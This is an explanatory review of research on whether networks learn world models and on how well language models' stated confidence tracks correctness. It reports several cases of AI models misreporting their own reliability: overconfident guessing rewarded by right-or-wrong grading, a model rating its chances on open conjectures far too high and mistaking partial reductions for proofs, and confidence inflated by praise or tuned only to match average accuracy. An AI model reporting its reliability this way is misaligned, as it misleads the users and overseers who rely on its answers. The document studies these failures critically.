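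A transformer trained to predict Othello moves evidently learned something useful about the board that its probe scores did not show. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Those scores suggest that learning Othello gave the network no useful bias towards the board. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both networks to judge which colour had more pieces, the one that had learned Othello got 95.6% right and the other 75.4%.

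The probe scores showed that the network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a coarser substitute for the board. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, but that network could still tell the intersections apart. The grouping helped because, when the network mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at the wrong one was often legal at the right one too. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have an accurate world model.

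### Planetary orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict planets' orbits had learned anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to many other problems.

They simulated planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position, which is already a good guess because planets move little between observations.

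In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network's extrapolations bore little relation to the oracle's, and it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then tested the central quantity in Newton's theory. The force between a planet and the sun has size

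*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true force vectors for 1% of the observations from our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Given an oracle's predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

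Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas may not show that. The formula cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) stays between about 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass, and it doesn't depend on distance. A search program has to return some formula, and one this flat suggests that the network's predictions contained little information about the force, rather than that the network followed a strange law. Either way, the network did not extrapolate as someone using Newton's law would.

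### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why and correct it. They made three changes to the training, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun.

The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that the best linear estimate of the coordinates from its tokens had an *R*² of only 0.86. A network with such an imprecise representation of space would have trouble calculating a distance, let alone a force. Using fewer bins made the representation more accurate, and supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need to learn one.

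With numerical coordinates, however, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and the predicted orbits could send planets into the sun or out of the system. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every size of training set.

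Neither change produced Newtonian representations. With the last 100 positions available, the network's method appeared closer to Kepler's. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activations with an *R*² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. The third change limited the network to the last two positions. This reversed the results, and *R*² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

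It is easy to see why two positions would favour the force. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Only the acceleration requires knowledge of gravity, and a network without access to the rest of the orbit almost has to compute something equivalent to it. Liu and colleagues thus built in an important part of the answer, that the future depends only on the very recent past, but not the law itself.

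Their evidence also differs in kind from Vafa and colleagues'. They used probes to find a representation of force, but did not report fine-tuning the new network to predict forces or repeating the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the network would extrapolate in a Newtonian way. Their simulation gave the sun the same gravitational strength every time, so the network could not have learned how force depends on the masses.

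The more Keplerian network predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two falling-body programs, also show that accurate prediction doesn't require a grasp of the law. But an ellipse, unlike a lookup table, is a real and general feature of these orbits, so a network that represents it has a model of the domain, though not the one the inductive bias probe tested for. A low score on the probe is evidence only against the particular world model the researchers chose to test.

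The two original failures therefore seem to have different causes. The taxi network had learned a map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. The orbit network probably had not learned Newton's law, since it lacked even a good representation of space, although Liu and colleagues looked only for a linear one.

### From small networks to language models

These experiments prove that, in a network of any size, excellent next-step prediction doesn't guarantee a particular world model. They are much weaker evidence about which world models large language models have. The orbit network was trained only on lists of coordinates, whereas a language model's training data include physics textbooks and explanations of how to use physical laws. Reasoning models can also write out their working, which none of the small networks could do.

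Vafa and colleagues tried both approaches on language models. In the taxi study, they used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed everyone's place. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, and checked whether it accepted the same further statements after each set. Its compression score was 0.21. With five statements per pair, GPT-4 would get that score if it contradicted itself on about 27% of the statements, which is a lot for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. But GPT-4 is an old model, and its score may be a poor guide to current ones.

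In the orbit study, three reasoning models from 2025, including o3, received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. They had to predict the force at the remaining times, and mostly did so poorly. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. All three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they more likely failed to recognise that it applied. GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished physics calculations suggest that newer models can use known laws in unfamiliar cases, at least when the problem specifies what to calculate.

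*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a language model can represent a structure without using it. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave open-weight models a long list of words produced by a random walk across it. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, with similar representations for words on neighbouring squares. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and tested the models on a new word. Even on a four-by-four grid, the models got only about 40% right. Some got more than 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule doesn't fully explain the failures. Leading reasoning models had some success with the original task but were still unreliable.

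In Lepori and colleagues' experiment, the words' representations reflected the grid less accurately when the words reappeared in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. The result therefore doesn't show that the full grid was available when the models needed it. A structure can degrade partway through a model's processing, and a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell where this happened.

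State tests are hard to apply more widely to language models because researchers have to know the true state after every history, as they do for a street map or a board game. Nobody has a comparable list of states for medicine or ordinary conversation.

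## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

Researchers can measure confidence even in subjects such as medicine, where nobody has a complete list of states. They only need to mark a system's answers right or wrong and record how sure it was of each one.

Confidence might indicate understanding because a learner who understands a subject should also know the limits of that understanding. For example, a student who understands the formula *d* = 0.5*gt*² knows that it leaves out air resistance, so she will trust it for a dropped hammer and doubt it for a feather. If she had only memorised the formula, she would have no reason to treat the two differently.

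### Calibration and discrimination

The usual summary of calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right, is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

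An ECE of 0 is perfect, but the result depends partly on where researchers draw the boundaries between bins. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system whose confidence is always 50% scores 0.25.

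Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all does not change it.

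### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra separates them. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group *k*, the system always states *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of its answers are right. Each right answer contributes (1 − *p*ₖ)² and each wrong one contributes *p*ₖ², so the group's average is

*o*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)² + (1 − *o*ₖ)*p*ₖ² = (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ)

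The right-hand side is smallest when *p*ₖ equals *o*ₖ, so a system gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

Now average over all the answers, and let *o* be the overall share that are right. The average of *o*ₖ is *o*, and the average of *o*ₖ² is *o*² plus the average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)². Substituting these gives

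Brier score = average of (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when answers given at different confidence levels differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of answers that are right.

Suppose three systems give the same answers to ten questions and get six right. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The other two divide the answers into the same two groups of five, one with four right answers and one with two, but differ in the confidence they assign to the groups.

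| Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% for five, 90% for five | 0.35 | 0.145 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.71 |

The system that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE can mislead for this reason. The system that reports 100% or 90% has the worst Brier score, but its confidence is more useful. A user who had seen its record could read 100% as 80% and 90% as 40%, which would give them the same information as the system in the middle row.

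### Early results with language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models that Anthropic had trained only to predict text. They treated the probability a model gave each lettered option on a multiple-choice question as its confidence in that option. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. The model was better at comparing the listed options than at judging whether any of them was right.

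They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether the models' own answers would be correct. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories.

The arithmetic result shows why one measure isn't enough. Despite the high AUROC, the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the Brier score fell to 0.042, while AUROC rose only to 0.99. The model had already ranked the arithmetic questions nearly correctly, and the extra training mostly corrected the probabilities it assigned to them.

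Such predictions could reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model knows. A person who understands no quantum gravity can still be sure that she will fail an exam on it. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was only modestly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty probably explains much of the result.

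### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Learning to predict text tends to make a model calibrated. If the model systematically gave some class of statements too much probability, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs.

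Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used this kind of grading. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses, and developers use such scores to choose between models.

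Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for errors was larger, as they should have. But when each error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The models were therefore overconfident even when the rules discouraged it, but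 researchers would have to change the rewards during training to establish whether earlier grading caused the overconfidence.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions were equally divided between spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and supposedly unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

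The table shows some of the results. The last column is *o*(1 − *o*), the Brier score each would have got by always stating its own average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
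| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, so its constant forecast already had a lower (better) score. Claude improved on its constant forecast by 0.079 by varying its confidence, about twice Gemini's improvement of 0.040. The human tester improved the most, by about 0.10. That figure is approximate because the tester's published scores for the four categories average 66% instead of 70.5%. One person with internet access is also a poor stand-in for people in general.

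Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better with a constant confidence of 55%. Most of its confidence values were near 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for choosing an option at random and saying 25%. Five models did worse than this, but the comparison is unfair to models that know something. A random guesser's uncertainty term is only 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, whereas a model that gets two-thirds of its answers right starts from about 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, although its confidence was clearly informative.

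The mix of questions also makes discrimination easier. A model could score well by being confident about calculations and unsure about kiosks, even if it could not tell which of its calculations were wrong. The best-calibrated models stated about 25% confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions but were right more often than that, so some of the answer options probably gave clues.

### Forecasting success on open problems

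Predicting whether one can solve an open problem is harder than judging a finished answer. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks working on them, with web access and several copies running in parallel.

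The researchers removed eight problems that someone, or the model itself, had solved before the forecasts, and five that did not pose a clear question as written. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
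| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 earned by always giving 50% confidence. Applying the decomposition to the five bands gives about 0.267 for reliability, 0.010 for resolution and 0.093 for uncertainty, so nearly all the avoidable error came from miscalibration. The ECE was 0.513.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the request. The model had to name 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%, so if it could find only 20, it had to inflate its forecasts for the others or leave the list incomplete. Almost half of its forecasts were below 60%, which fits this explanation. But it also solved only three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89%, well above the cut-off. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. For one problem with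 a forecast of 85%, it reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but could not prove them.

The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were useful for ranking problems, but there were only nine successes, and some were closely related. Two used the same compactness argument, and three others belonged to one family of problems. When the researchers resampled the results while keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also don't say how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on problems it considered promising, the forecasts would have partly caused the successes they predicted.

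The study is therefore strong evidence that the model overestimated its chances of solving the problems, and weak evidence that it could rank the problems by those chances. It gives little evidence of how well the model understood the nine problems it solved.

### Training for calibration

The simplest way to improve a model's calibration is to adjust one number, the *temperature*, which changes nothing the model has learned. Raising the temperature makes all of the model's probabilities less extreme without changing which option it ranks first, so its answers stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model was badly overconfident after reinforcement learning, but that adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on three tests.

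Developers can also reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* after each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating *q* = *p*. Some other proper scoring rules, such as a logarithmic penalty, can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

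They trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 100% confidence would get the same ECE and AUROC. With the added penalty, accuracy barely changed, at 62.1%, but ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. These results support Kalai and colleagues' explanation, because changing the reward changed the model's overconfidence.

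Accuracy hardly moved, so the training did not teach the model many new answers. It may not have taught the model much about its own reliability either. Even with ordinary training, the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, so the information was available but missing from its stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same and reached a similar conclusion by examining activations. Training lowered that model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Its internal representations changed little, so the researchers infer that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already present. This evidence is indirect, because a small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour.

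*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives a simple example of a faulty report. A model correctly answered "lignite" when asked to name a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed ignorance when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" After training to make its answers and reports consistent, it answered "lignite" both times.

Training can also improve calibration without making confidence more informative. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied Damani and colleagues' reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of its stated confidence values were below 50%, and reinforcement learning can reward only values that a model outputs. The model shifted between a few high values until its average confidence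 about matched its average accuracy, which is close to stating that average every time. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. When Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values, both calibration and discrimination improved.

The confidence a model should learn to report also depends on when someone asks for it. Finlay and colleagues argue that before the model reasons, its confidence should match how often it solves the question over many attempts. Afterwards, its confidence should reflect whether this particular answer is right. Accurate confidence before reasoning is closer to knowing the limits of one's understanding, because a model can judge finished answers well merely by noticing slips in its working.

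### Calibration without understanding

Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers would never state a falsehood if it replied "I don't know" to every question it did not contain. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, could similarly get a perfect score on every measure in this section. Suppose its entries are all correct, and it is tested on 50 times that are in the table and 50 that are not. It gives the stored distances with 100% confidence and answers "zero metres" with 0% confidence for the other times. Its ECE and Brier score are 0 and its AUROC is 1, but it contains no rule that relates distance to time. A system can get perfect scores by detecting whether an answer is stored, so these scores do not show that it understands how the facts are connected.

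A system can also have the right rule and be badly calibrated. EQUATION, the program with the formula, is right on 76% of falls affected by air resistance. If it were certain of every answer, its ECE on those falls would be 0.24 and its AUROC would be 0.5, far worse than the table's.

EQUATION's overconfidence is evidence that it does not understand when air resistance matters, but it could still represent how gravity relates distance to time. A physicist might reasonably say that fully understanding the formula also requires knowing when it fails, but that is a different target of understanding from the relation between distance and time.

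An examiner can learn more about understanding from confidence by changing the conditions and checking whether confidence changes when it should. If the examiner asked about a hammer and a feather falling for a time that isn't in the table, LOOK-UP would have no confidence in either answer, and EQUATION would be certain of both. Someone who understood the formula's limits would be more confident about the hammer. A language model might show the same pattern only because it had learned that feathers are a standard exception, so the examiner could then put the feather in a vacuum, where confidence should rise again.

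Kadavath and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind. They had trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its confidence rose when they added a relevant source or a useful hint for a maths problem. Its confidence also responded appropriately to misleading hints, so it was not just reacting to extra text. However, a model could recognise a good hint without identifying what made the problem hard, whereas the feather test requires it to link its low confidence to a particular assumption in the formula.

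## Whether different readings of confidence agree

Researchers get confidence values from language models in several ways, and they can calculate calibration and discrimination from any of them. They often treat these values as interchangeable. If they aren't, a claim that a model knows the limits of its understanding may hold for one reading of its confidence but not another.

### Asking, sampling and probing

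The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, or for a label such as "likely" or "almost certain". Users of commercial models often have no alternative, because many of these models don't output the probabilities they assign to words.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that is unsure of a fact may give a different answer each time. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's in Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how widely the answers spread over different meanings. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*,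 then

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *p*ₖ × ln *p*ₖ)

If ten answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" all mean Paris, the entropy is 0. If five name one city, three another and two a third, it is 1.03. If all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it, rather than counting all answers equally.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. It therefore misses a falsehood that a model has learned and repeats every time, because the entropy is then 0. Small samples are another problem. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples will miss it 59% of the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce this problem with better estimates from a limited number of answers.

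The third way is to train a probe on the model's activations to predict either whether an answer will be right or whether sampled answers would disagree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes could predict semantic entropy from activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. But probes trained directly on correctness did better on questions like those in the training data.

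A probe predicts whatever its training labels recorded, sampling measures how stable an answer is, and asking the model for its confidence gives an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. We shouldn't expect the three to match exactly, but if they all reflect one internal state, they should rank the model's answers in a similar order.

### An audit of five small models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares all three readings in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets tested factual recall, one each on popular subjects, obscure subjects and facts chosen to be difficult. The other three covered school arithmetic, easier competition maths and harder competition maths.

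The researchers set five hypotheses, and rules for judging them, before they saw the results. Two hypotheses failed, the results did not support a third, and they partly supported a fourth. The fifth compared models with and without training to follow instructions. The researchers could not test it because the model without this training used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea".

Ghosh and colleagues hypothesized that models' stated confidence would be stable across three ways of asking, but the hypothesis failed. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels, and decided whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The hypothesis required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing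 decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and passing decisions.

Of the 15,000 stated confidence numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Numbers that vary so little can't rank answers well, which partly explains the low correlations. The formats also gave contradictory results. Under that scoring, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

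The other failed hypothesis was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated reading and stated confidence the worst. The overall calibration errors of these two readings were too close to tell apart, but they were measured on partly different sets of questions. The table compares all three readings on the 842 test questions that had all three. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

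| Reading | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but only half the resolution of sampling agreement. Always stating 28% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on this score by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056.

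The low calibration error is weak evidence about the confidence the models originally expressed, because these values were recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set. The recalibrated values stayed close to average accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations they never rose above 50%. Their resolution may also come largely from recalibration, which gives lower values to answers from a hard set than to answers from an easy one. This helps separate right answers from wrong ones even if the model's original statements are uninformative. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe also rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration, an increase that Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

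They also tested how early in the network a probe could predict whether ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. Their planned test, at five depths, gave only marginal evidence that probes could do this earlier for factual recall than for maths. In a follow-up at 21 depths, probes became informative on average 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for maths.

A simple classifier given only the words of the question did better than the earliest informative probe in nine of the 11 recall comparisons, so the early probe results don't show that a model recognises an unfamiliar fact almost immediately. Questions about people's occupations, for example, might get more consistent answers than questions about film directors, and a classifier could learn this from the wording. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the word classifier in all 11 comparisons, but the researchers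 had included only cases where some probe did so.

The readings sometimes disagree in small models from one family, so researchers need to check whether they agree. These results don't establish how much the readings disagree in leading models, which may be much better at expressing confidence, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on ConfidenceBench suggest. The audit also used only about 100 test questions for each combination, and the matched comparison covered just ten of the 30 combinations.

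### Stated confidence and internal signals

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar divergence across 30 open-weight models. On eight classification tasks, they compared a model's stated confidence from 0 to 10 with the probability it gave to the option it chose. When they averaged each reading over a task, the two correlated at 0.48 across tasks, models and prompts. Across questions within a task, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The question-level figure matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

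Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model gives a confidence of 9 for nearly every answer, any differences in internal probability between those answers are lost. The tone of the prompt can make this worse. In a test of three models, adding praise raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with the internal probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks had similar effects. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

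How well stated confidence agreed with semantic entropy depended on the task. For the ten instruction-tuned models with published figures, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy averaged about 0.40 on trivia and 0.08 on questions from conversations about a text. Trivia questions usually have one short answer, which may make disagreement between sampled answers easier to interpret.

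A probe can be better calibrated than stated confidence without containing more information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of news events would be right. For a forecasting model with eight billion parameters, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But the two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The stated probabilities were mainly too high. Forecasts given about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time.

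The probe was trained on forecasts already marked right or wrong, and the same marks could also have been used to correct the stated probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison on maths problems, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. After recalibration, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities the model gave to its words.

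Other results suggest that activations sometimes contain information missing from stated confidence. For forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probabilities. The probe still had a clear advantage after the researchers excluded cases where the model had written a probability partway through its reasoning. Recalibration can't explain this advantage, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

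The readings can also change together when the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the forecasting model's prompt or added a misleading one, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases.

### Where stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. Their main test model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They showed it a trivia question and its own answer, then asked for a confidence label. They focused on the line break immediately after the answer. Gemma processes text in order, so its activations there can't depend on the later request.

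The researchers replaced these activations with ones from other questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's stated confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect, and swaps one position later produced no such shifts. Gemma had therefore already computed some assessment of its answer before the request. That assessment was probably not the only source of its stated confidence. With a short prompt, preventing the final position from using the line break changed the reply in at most about 21% of cases, compared with roughly 10% for a control.

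The probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. However, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was correct less accurately than the average probability of the words did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

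Asking a question can also change the state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four emotional or mental states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models and compared the probes' readings with the models' own ratings. Asking for a rating shifted the readings, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. The ratings followed the readings taken after the question much more closely than those taken before it. A rating therefore may not describe the model's state before the question. Confidence may behave differently, since Gemma used activations from before the request.

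### Whether confidence affects decisions

If a model uses its confidence, changing that confidence should change whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline when the recalibrated probability of its chosen answer was 0.1 higher. The question's difficulty and wording were much weaker predictors of whether it declined.

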